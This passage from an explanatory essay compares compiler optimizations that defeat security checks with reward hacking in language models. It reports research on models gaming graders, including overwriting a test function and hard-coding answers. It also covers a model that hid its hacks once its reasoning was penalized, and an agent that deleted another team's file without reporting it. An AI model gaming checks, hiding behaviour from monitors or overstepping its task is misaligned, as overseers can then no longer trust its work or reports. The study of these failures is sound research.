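The expression in parentheses is 1 if x is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Since −1 is less than both, the function should always return 1, but it returned 0 when compiled with CompCert. C requires a signed comparison in this case, and an unsigned one would give the wrong result because it would treat −1 as a huge number. The mistake was in the unverified front end. Partly in response to this and similar reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types.

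In the link-time study, Le and colleagues used CompCert to reject invalid test programs and found two more faults in it. CompCert ran a program that read past the end of one row of a two-dimensional array, and it accepted a main function with an invalid return type. In both cases, it failed to reject an invalid program rather than mistranslating a valid one.

CompCert's record supports the missing-checks explanation, but CompCert also performs fewer optimizations and so produces slower code, as Le and colleagues note. Someone who believes that optimization pressure causes the bugs could argue that CompCert avoided them by attempting fewer optimizations.

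Attempting less optimization is not enough to make a compiler reliable. Yang and colleagues found that TCC, a small C compiler that does not optimize across statement boundaries, was "much buggier" than GCC and LLVM. They suggest that code inspection, heavy use and other checks could make a compiler this simple trustworthy. GCC and LLVM have had much more of these.

Neither comparison is well controlled. TCC has far fewer users than GCC, and CompCert's developers chose optimizations that they could prove correct. A cleaner experiment would add the loop and vector optimizations of -O3 to a verified compiler, prove them correct, and test the compiler as heavily as Csmith tested CompCert. If the compiler still produced no wrong code, it would be much easier to attribute the extra bugs at -O3 to unchecked code than to strong optimization.

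## Correct optimizations that defeat the programmer's intent

Even a compiler with no bugs can remove a programmer's safety check, because programmers often rely on behavior that the language standard leaves undefined or never mentions.

### A deleted overflow check

A signed 32-bit integer can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647. On ordinary processors, adding 10 to 2,147,483,640 wraps around to −2,147,483,646. An attacker may be able to exploit this, for example by making a program reserve too little memory for some data. Programmers often guard against it like this:

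```
if (x + 10 < x)
    abort();
```

The sum can be smaller than x only if it has wrapped, so the test looks reasonable. But signed overflow is undefined behavior in C. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (Ruohonen and Sierszecki, 2026) quotes the 1999 standard, which defines undefined behavior as behavior for which it "imposes no requirements". Dividing by zero and reading through a null pointer (one that refers to nothing) are also undefined. Compiler developers let optimizers assume that a program never does any of these things.

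Oh and Kim (2026), in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, explain how a compiler handles the check:

1. It finds a signed addition, x + 10.
2. It assumes that the addition never overflows.
3. Without overflow, x + 10 is always greater than x, so the test is always false.
4. Code that depends on a false test never runs, so the compiler deletes the test and the call to abort.

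The check matters for only ten values of x, from 2,147,483,638 to 2,147,483,647, and these are exactly the values for which the standard imposes no requirements. The deletion would therefore pass translation validation too.

A programmer using the name felix-gcc reported the same problem to GCC's developers in *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away* (2007). In one run posted in the discussion, a program was supposed to stop unless `a + 100` was greater than `a`. It continued, and printed `a + 100` as −2,147,483,549 and `a` as 2,147,483,647.

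The optimization level does not reliably predict whether a compiler will delete an overflow check. Guninski (2019), in *Controversy and exploitability of gcc issue 30475 |assert(int+100 > int)|*, found that Clang kept the check at -O0 and deleted it at -O3, while GCC deleted it at every level. Programmers can avoid the problem by testing the value before adding to it. The condition x > 2,147,483,647 − 10 cannot overflow, so the compiler has to keep it.

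Compilers also delete checks for null pointers. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) describes a Linux function that read data through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null. Because reading through a null pointer is undefined behavior, the compiler inferred that the pointer could not be null and removed the check, which created a security hole.

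### Passwords left in memory

Compilers can remove security protections even from programs with no undefined behavior. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) gives the example of a function that reads a password, computes a hash from it, overwrites the password with zeros and returns the hash. Because nothing reads the zeros, the overwrite is what compiler developers call a dead store, and optimizers routinely delete dead stores to save time. The password then stays in memory, where an attacker might reach it through a flaw elsewhere in the program.

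The compiler's specification, the C standard, protects a program's observable behavior, such as its output, but not the secrecy of data left in memory after the program has finished using it.

Other optimizations can expose secrets in similar ways. Suppose a program loads a secret only if it is running with special privileges. If the compiler treats this as the usual case, it may load the secret before checking the privileges, then erase it if they are missing. The final value is the same, but the secret is briefly in memory when the programmer meant to keep it out.

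Leaks like these are much harder to check for than wrong answers. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that an algorithm can efficiently decide whether dead stores were removed correctly, but that no algorithm can always decide whether the removal introduced a new leak. Their method removes only some dead stores but is guaranteed not to add leaks. They also show that for several other optimizations, any correct transformation is also secure.

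### Code written to take constant time

The time a program takes can also reveal a secret. Suppose a program compares a 16-byte secret with a user's guess and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure precisely how long the comparison takes can find the bytes one by one, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸. *DALC-CT* (2026) recounts that Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that timing could reveal the secret keys of widely used encryption systems.

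Cryptographers therefore write constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on the secret. A constant-time comparison examines all 16 bytes even if the first is wrong. A compiler can remove this extra work as redundant. D'Silva and colleagues describe a function with two branches that each perform three multiplications, so that an observer can't tell which one ran. One branch repeats the same calculation, so the compiler produces code that does it only once, which makes that branch faster.

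The standard doesn't restrict running time, so the compiler breaks no rule. According to Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025), researchers at ETH Zurich tested eight cryptographic libraries in 44,604 experiments and found vulnerabilities that compilers had introduced. Cryptographers try to prevent such vulnerabilities by writing assembly code, disguising their calculations or turning off optimization. But *Fun with flags* (2025) warns that newer compilers can recognize many of the disguises and undo them.

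*Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a more direct solution developed by Trail of Bits, a security company. Programmers mark where a program has to choose between two values without branching, and LLVM then leaves those choices alone. The change to LLVM was still under review in December 2025.

### What an observer can see

D’Silva and colleagues call the common problem the correctness-security gap. It arises when an optimization preserves what a program computes but breaks a security guarantee in its source code. They explain it by asking what an observer can see. Take two tiny programs:

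| Program | First step | Second step | Final x | Final y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 5 | y = x + 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | x = 3 | y = x + 3 | 3 | 6 |

The two programs look the same to someone who sees only the final value of y, but not to someone who can read all of memory. Whether a compiler may replace one with the other depends on which observer matters.

Researchers have formally proved that dead-store elimination and the other optimizations in these examples are correct. The proofs are sound, but like most proofs of compiler correctness, they use a model of the computer in which a function's local variables stop existing when it returns and calculations take no time. The model therefore leaves out memory contents and timing that an attacker can observe.

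### How many cases researchers have found

In 2023, Xu, Lu and colleagues, in *Silent Bugs Matter*, published the most thorough survey of these problems, which they call compiler-introduced security bugs. To qualify, code had to be secure without optimization and become insecure through an optimization that followed the language standard. They spent about 1,500 hours going through 4,827 reports, of which 1,601 came from the GCC and LLVM bug trackers and 3,226 were changes to Linux. They found 122 such bugs:

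| What the compiler did | In bug trackers | In Linux | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed security-related code | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Reordered code whose order mattered | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Introduced unsafe instructions | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Left sensitive data where it should not be | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| Broke a guarantee about timing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Made an attack on the processor's guesswork possible | 0 | 1 | 1 |

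In the 95 bugs in the first three rows, the compiler makes assumptions that conflict with what the programmer's code relies on. In one reordering bug, a program checked whether a divisor was zero and, if so, called an error function that never returns. The compiler assumed that the function would return, so it moved the division ahead of the check, and the program crashed.

The other 27 bugs concern properties that the standard does not cover. Only two of them came from the bug trackers. Xu and colleagues suspect that users don't report such bugs because they know compilers make no promises about these properties. The mix of bugs therefore depends heavily on where researchers look, and the total does not show how often such bugs occur.

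Xu and colleagues also tested how many of the bugs they could reproduce were prevented or caught at each optimization level:

| Setting | Stopped in GCC | Stopped in Clang | GCC slowdown | Clang slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -O3 | 10% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| -O2 | 6% | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| -O1 | 26% | 16% | 21% | 4% |
| -O0 | 68% | 80% | 211% | 170% |
| Selected optimizations restricted | 61% | 48% | 24% | 8% |

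(The slowdowns are relative to -O3. Most of the bugs stopped at -O2 and -O3 were ones that triggered a compiler warning.)

Turning optimization off greatly reduces these bugs, which supports the pressure explanation, but going from -O2 to -O3 makes almost no difference. In GCC, restricting a few optimizations stopped nearly as many bugs as -O0, with about a ninth of the slowdown. The assumptions the optimizer may use seem to matter more than how much it optimizes.

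Oh and Kim used a tool called CISBFuzz to search for new cases. They started from 34 programs containing security-related code and made ten random changes to each, one at a time, in LLVM's intermediate representation. They discarded 110 of the 340 altered programs as broken, then compiled the rest with and without optimization and looked for differences in behavior. They tried many inputs on programs that accept input. They found 23 new cases in LLVM 18, four of which appeared only with particular inputs.

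These cases are weaker evidence about real software than the ones from Linux. The findings center on "undef", a special value that stands for an unspecified number. In one case, the tool had replaced the variable in an overflow check with undef, so the check no longer tested a definite value and LLVM could treat it as false. Oh and Kim acknowledge that compilers might never produce such code from a real program. LLVM's developers closed all 23 reports, saying the behavior was intended.

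*CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) classified 280 of 429 test programs from GCC and LLVM bug reports as showing compiler-introduced security bugs. This total is not comparable with the earlier count of 122 because it uses a broader definition that includes ordinary miscompilations that affect security.

### The dispute over the C standard

When felix-gcc asked GCC's developers to stop deleting overflow checks, they closed the report as invalid. They argued that the standard clearly makes signed overflow undefined, and that programmers can easily check for it in ways the standard allows. Programmers who want overflow to wrap can use the option `-fwrapv`. The developers said that making this the default would slow down programs that follow the standard.

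Critics care more about existing code. "Your obligation is also not to break apps that depend on you," felix-gcc wrote. Another participant asked who would search millions of lines of old code for the faulty checks. felix-gcc also objected that GCC was inconsistent because it produced a negative number and then removed a test for whether the number was negative.

GCC developer Ian Lance Taylor replied that this confused two categories in the C standard. A compiler must choose and document a result for "implementation-defined" behavior, but it need not be consistent for undefined behavior. His reply settles what the standard permits, but not whether the standard describes well what C programmers need.

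There is good evidence that real software departs from the standard. Ruohonen and Sierszecki rebuilt most of a Linux desktop with a tool that logs undefined behavior as it happens, then carried out 59 everyday tasks, such as browsing the web and adding 2 + 2 in a calculator. The tool logged nearly 11,000 distinct warnings from 32 programs and libraries. Logging in alone produced more than 500. Most of the warnings came from one graphics library, and such tools give false alarms, so the total does not measure the number of security holes.

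Programmers often don't know what compilers assume. Xu and colleagues surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years' experience in C. About 90% knew what undefined behavior was, but only 48% knew that compilers assume it never happens, and 42% knew that this could create security bugs. Respondents rated responsibility for such bugs at an average of 5.8 on a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer) to 9 (entirely the compiler). The researchers recruited respondents through universities, companies and personal contacts, so the sample may not be typical.

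The dispute is also about speed. The standard originally left signed overflow undefined so that addition could take a single instruction on every processor, even though processors then represented negative numbers in different ways. Modern processors use the same representation, but compiler developers have since found other uses for the rule. Popescu and Lopes describe a loop that uses a 32-bit counter to find elements of an array on a 64-bit processor. If the counter might wrap, the compiler has to convert it to 64 bits on every pass. Assuming that it never wraps makes the loop up to 40% faster on some processors.

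Gains like that are rare in complete programs. Popescu and Lopes modified LLVM so that they could switch off 18 ways it exploits undefined behavior, then ran 129 performance tests on 24 programs. Exploiting undefined behavior brought minimal gains overall. The largest slowdown they analyzed from switching it off was 13%, and link-time optimization recovered the loss. On ARM processors with link-time optimization, switching it off often made programs faster. The case for letting compilers exploit undefined behavior is therefore strong for certain loops but weak in general.

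Compilers can also remove checks without assuming anything about the programmer. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) presents a tool that deletes a safety check only after proving that the check can never fail. The potential speedup is sometimes large, as with a matrix multiplication routine in the Julia programming language that runs 4.15 times as fast with its safety checks turned off. The tool would keep a check that guards against a real overflow, because that check can fail.

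### Closer to reward hacking than to miscompilation

Deleting the overflow check satisfies the specification, as reward hacking does but a miscompilation does not, so checking more carefully against the same specification doesn't help. The methods that exposed miscompilations are therefore poorly suited to finding these problems. Csmith avoids generating programs with undefined behavior, and comparing printed outputs cannot reveal a leftover password or a difference in timing. Compiler developers usually mark reports of such problems as invalid, so the earlier bug counts exclude most of them.

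This class of problem also fits the pressure explanation better than miscompilation does. Linux's developers replaced an ordinary command for erasing secrets with a special one that GCC would not delete. Xu and colleagues report that the developers later had to repair the replacement twice, first because of a GCC optimization and then because of Clang. The standard had not changed, but stronger or different optimizers used more of the freedom it allowed. Knowing GCC's rules lets a programmer predict that it will delete a particular overflow check, but not what future optimizers will do.

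The resemblance to reward hacking has a limit, though, because GCC and LLVM do not search for ways to defeat safety checks.

A correctness proof like CompCert's would not remove these problems if it used the same standard, because the deletions are correct by that standard. Changing the specification helps. With `-fwrapv`, signed overflow has a defined result, so the compiler has to preserve the overflow check even at -O3. The same approach works for timing. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) is part of a line of research that includes a C compiler proven to keep constant-time code constant-time.

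Those proofs still depend on a model of what an attacker can observe. In the last row of Xu and colleagues' table of bugs, the compiler turned a list of cases into a range check followed by a jump to an address read from a lookup table. To save time, a processor may predict the result of the check and begin the jump before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, from which an attacker can work out what was in memory. A proof that covers only the instructions whose results the processor keeps would miss this leak.

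## What more training pressure does to AI behavior

Compiler users choose among a handful of optimization levels, but researchers can increase the optimization pressure on a language model in small steps, by drawing more samples or training for longer, while keeping the tasks the same. They also need a measure of true quality that isn't used in the optimization. Human judgments could provide one, but a long experiment needs more of them than most researchers can afford.

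### A formula for the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its score as the truth and called it the gold reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold reward.

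The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. If R is the gain in gold reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas describe the curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The constant a measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly further optimization reduces it. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model.

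Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. Then R = d − 0.2d², which peaks at d = 2.5, where its slope, 1 − 0.4d, is zero. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach.

| Samples | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
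| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, and the decline is gradual. Drawing 60,000 samples instead of 1,400 would reduce the gain by only about 7%.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the peak gain is 1.36, at a d of about 2.7 and a KL divergence of 7.4. The gain falls back to zero at a KL divergence of about 55.

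Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could forecast the curve. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit the results when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so measurements on a few sizes helped predict the others. This is good evidence that the size of the divergence can be predicted.

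The peak's location is harder to forecast than the curve's general shape. In the best-of-n example, if b were 0.16 instead of 0.2, the peak would come at about 47,000 samples instead of 1,400. A researcher who had seen only the start of the curve would have to estimate b from a slight bend. Outside the laboratory, developers also have no gold reward to fit a formula to. They can see the score they are optimizing, but Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it.

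Some of the researchers' other results contradict common expectations. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its reward model score and its gold reward was nearly the same. The larger model was no quicker to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence from the initial model, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

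"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure across methods, because reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward.

The decline in gold reward also rules out the benign case, in which errors are independent and normally distributed. The reward models must have made more harmful errors, such as overrating particular kinds of bad answers.

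The same pattern appears when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fit the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline.

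### Whether there is only one peak

A developer who sees true quality start to fall would like to know whether it could recover under still more pressure. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied this for best-of-n and similar methods. Their theorem applies when more pressure steadily shifts probability from lower-scoring to higher-scoring answers, as it does in best-of-n sampling. It states that the average true reward then has at most one turning point, which leaves four possibilities:

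- True reward rises throughout.
- It rises, then falls. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold.
- It falls, then rises.
- It falls throughout.

Khalaf and colleagues named their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but steady improvement is one of its four possible outcomes, so an imperfect score does not make a decline inevitable. If the theorem holds, the true reward has at most one peak as the number of samples increases, which makes the best number easy to find. Their algorithm for finding it needs the true reward for a set of answers as well as their scores.

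The theorem's stated conditions are not quite sufficient, however. Suppose that answers are good if their scores fall between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and worthless otherwise. A single sample is good 30% of the time, and the higher-scoring of two is good 33% of the time. This falls to 1% for the highest-scoring of 100 samples, but rises to almost 100% for the highest-scoring of 100,000. Best-of-n sampling meets the theorem's conditions, but in this example quality rises, falls and rises again as n increases.

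For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if average true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. This pattern is plausible for a reward model that is accurate for ordinary answers and misleading for extreme ones, but a developer would have to check it.

### How much pressure the data can support

A reward model that has seen more human preferences should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues confirmed this but found no clean formula for the effect of more data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the largest KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

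√min(log M, K)

The formula combines two limits. The language model can't move far enough to produce the best answers reliably if K is small, and the data isn't sufficient to identify those answers if M is small. Raising K much beyond log M therefore brings little or no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward can never exceed

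σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With σ = 1, p = 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7 and the most that any method could gain is 4.2. Ten times as much data raises the logarithm to 11.0 and the limit to 4.7, an improvement of only 12%. A developer who wants to add pressure steadily therefore needs exponentially more data.

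To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each reward model to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward it achieved. For the smallest reward model, growth in line with √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for growth in line with M.

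Growth in line with log M, without the square root, explained 99.0%, so this test barely distinguishes it from √log M. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the preference labels, log M fitted the smallest model's results slightly better, while √log M fitted the larger models' results better. The data strongly support that gains grow very slowly with more comparisons, but the exact formula is less certain.

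The theory also provides little information about how far true reward falls after the peak. The proof uses an ideal reward model that gives each answer its expected true reward given the data. Optimizing harder against such a model cannot lower average true reward, because the model's errors cancel out on average, so the gain levels off. A decline requires a reward model that makes systematic mistakes, as real ones do. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-n selection and a mathematically idealized form of reinforcement learning, and did not train a language model against the reward models.

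### High scores without correct answers

True quality is simpler to measure in mathematics, because researchers can check the final answers. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The reward came from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, and there was no extra reward for a correct answer.

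With one reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With another, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which scored well because the reward model checked for wrong steps and the sentence contained none.

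Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the first model's improvement came from style alone. On problems from the following year's competition, its average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. When they reworded the trained model's answers without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472. About 43% of the gain therefore came from phrasing that the reward model scored more highly.

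The score and the accuracy diverged while the problems stayed the same, as the pressure explanation predicts. But the problems were far too hard for this 1.5-billion-parameter model, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment does not show what the same pressure would have done on problems the model could often solve.

### When a loophole takes over

In training on programming tasks, use of a loophole may stay rare for many steps and then spread quickly. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before training began, when this would happen. They collected data from 325 training runs that used 33 recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the number of samples per problem and the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. The runs produced more than 19.3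 million answers and took about 9,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

The tasks were medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and the researchers planted one of two loopholes in each run. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned but didn't show `run_tests()`, a function that would judge the solution. A model could write its own version that accepted anything, and the grader would run it. In the other 20 runs, the grader accepted any program that passed the few examples in the prompt. One program for coloring a grid returned the right numbers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size.

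A program received half a point for compiling and three more points for passing either the full tests or the loophole's weaker check, so a successful hack scored as high as an honest solution. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. Some models that cheated more at the start took much longer to reach the onset. In the runs with visible examples, hard-coded answers were at first much rarer than honest but wrong programs that happened to pass, but eventually became dominant. The onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe, because each run samples different answers.

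Drawing more samples per problem could make hacking start earlier, even with the same starting model and problems. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a larger sample being more likely to include a rare hack, which training then reinforces. In their default recipe, each training step used 16 problems with 16 samples each, or 256 answers. If one answer in 1,000 is a hack, a given step has a 23% chance of including at least one. With 64 samples per problem, the chance is 64%.

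The order of the problems also mattered. Starting with the easy ones, a common choice, led to hacking earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for late in training, when there are few honest solutions to compete with the hacks. The risk can therefore change even if the total amount of training stays the same.

### Forecasting the onset

SimHack, the simulator that gives the paper its name, ignores the billions of parameters in a language model. For each problem, it keeps only the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It then repeats a simple cycle:

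1. Select the problems that the recipe schedules for this step.
2. Draw random outcomes for each one from the current probabilities.
3. Adjust the probabilities on all the problems, according to which outcomes earned more reward than the others.

The third step uses numbers that the simulator learns from real runs, such as how much a successful hack on one problem encourages hacks on another. Because the outcomes are random, repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

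Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using one recipe. They then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, using only the answers that model gave before training. They compared these predictions with real runs and with a forecast based on five real runs of each recipe.

| Recipe for the larger model | Error of the simulator | Error of five real runs |
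|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, version 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, version 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 samples per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 samples per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

(The errors are for the median onset. Except where the table gives a different setting, the recipes used a random order and 16 samples per problem.)

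The simulator's average error was less than half that of five real runs. The real runs did badly because the onset varies so much that the median of five is often far from the median of the next five. The ten small runs behind the simulator used about as much computing as three runs of the larger model.

The zeros in the first row probably mean that hacking never took over at the lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step as the onset in such cases, which makes a perfect prediction easy. Excluding that recipe, the simulator still has a lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9%.

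It predicted unusually early onsets less well, and these matter more to a cautious developer than typical ones. Its predictions of the point by which 20% of runs had reached onset were only slightly better than those from five real runs.

The forecasts were still good enough to improve training. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orders for the problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones, and before that point the models produced slightly more solutions that were both correct and honest.

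Someone with the simulator could therefore estimate when hacking typically began and tell which training recipes were riskier, but could not predict the step at which a particular run would start hacking. The result also contradicts a simple version of the pressure explanation, in which the number of training steps alone determines how much a model hacks.

These forecasts may not carry over to the largest AI systems. Both models were small, and all eight test recipes involved the `run_tests()` loophole and the same pool of problems that the simulator had learned from. The researchers had planted the loopholes and knew how to detect them. The simulator learns from runs in which hacking has already occurred, so it can't predict hacking through a loophole that nobody has noticed. The closest equivalent for compilers would be forecasting how often a known bug will occur, which is much easier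 than predicting where the next bug will be.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also try to train hacking away by penalizing it, which adds another target for optimization. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning.

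Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61% during training. Meanwhile, solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only what the model wrote would have concluded that open discussion of shortcuts, and perhaps hacking itself, had fallen by more than half. The penalty was meant to discourage hacking but also rewarded the model for not mentioning it, which is easier to learn than solving the task properly. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

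In a second, comparable run where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% increase in signs of hacking, since ordinary training may have produced that anyway.

The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so reading that reasoning remained useful. But the more strongly a developer optimizes against what a monitor can detect, the weaker a lack of alerts becomes as evidence that the model isn't hacking.

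### Newer models that cheat less

OpenAI's latest results suggest that training pressure alone does not determine how much models cheat. If it did, more heavily trained generations should be worse. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behavior. OpenAI says it made improvements throughout development, from the mix of data in the first stage of training to the way it graded answers during reinforcement learning.

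The flags include behavior other than reward hacking, so they do not give a hacking rate for either model. OpenAI also warns in the system card, the technical report that accompanies the model, that evaluation awareness limits what the tests can show. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so a lower count could partly reflect a model's greater ability to recognize tests.

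Independent tests also found low rates of cheating in some of the newest models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, published in December 2026. Gray Swan tested models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of the tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

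In one scenario, the tester asked a model to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The model deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Cheating here includes crossing a boundary to finish a task, so the rates are not directly comparable with those from programming tests.

The wide range shows that companies can train a capable model without a high hacking rate. But Gray Swan compared different companies' models at a single point in time. The companies differ in training data, grading, safeguards and amount of training, so the tests can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

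The comparison between Astra and Sol has the same weakness as the one between old and new compilers. Compiler developers fixed bugs while they added optimizations, and OpenAI changed its grading along with everything else. The improvement is evidence against the idea that more training must produce more cheating whatever developers do. It fits the missing-checks explanation well, but it is also consistent with training pressure increasing cheating and better grading more than offsetting the increase.

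Developers must continually improve their grading because they keep building new training tasks and more capable models find new ways around the tests. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic report as evidence that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could filter them out or fix them.

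## What harder tasks do to AI behavior

Researchers can test the effect of difficulty by giving the same trained model easier and harder versions of a task and counting how often it cheats on each.

### Harder versions of the same task

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* comes closest to this design, with five levels of difficulty in each of its three games:

| Game | What changes | Easiest level | Hardest level |
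|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| Sliding puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle it | 5 | 50 |

At every level, the model could browse a small set of files, including one with the solution and one with the game's source code, which had a deliberate bug. The Wordle bug, for example, filled out any guess shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word. The software recorded a hack whenever the model opened the solution or used the bug.

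The researchers ran five models ten times at each level of each game, for 750 runs. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. With only ten runs, a single hack moves a rate by ten percentage points, so the agreement across models and games is more convincing than any one result. Harder levels of Tower of Hanoi and the sliding puzzle also take more moves, which gives a model more time to come across the files. Wordle doesn't have this problem, because its hardest level allows the fewest guesses.

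Raising the stakes had much less effect. The researchers simply told some models to win, promised others rewards and punishments, and told others that another model would replace them if they lost. Hack rates changed little, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked slightly less when the stakes were higher. Telling models not to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

Making the loophole harder to use also reduced hacking. In another Wordle test, the researchers moved the solution from a file whose location was given in the prompt to an encrypted file among many decoys. Two of the five models opened the file every time the prompt gave its location and never when it didn't. These results fit the hypothesis that a model takes a loophole when it is easier than the honest solution.

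A separate test compared 12 models on 21 games without varying the difficulty. In the two-player games, a model could cheat by reading or changing its opponent's instructions.

| Model | Average hack rate | Games won without hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.0% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 13.8% | 48.3% |
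| o3 | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 22.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.3% | 52.6% |
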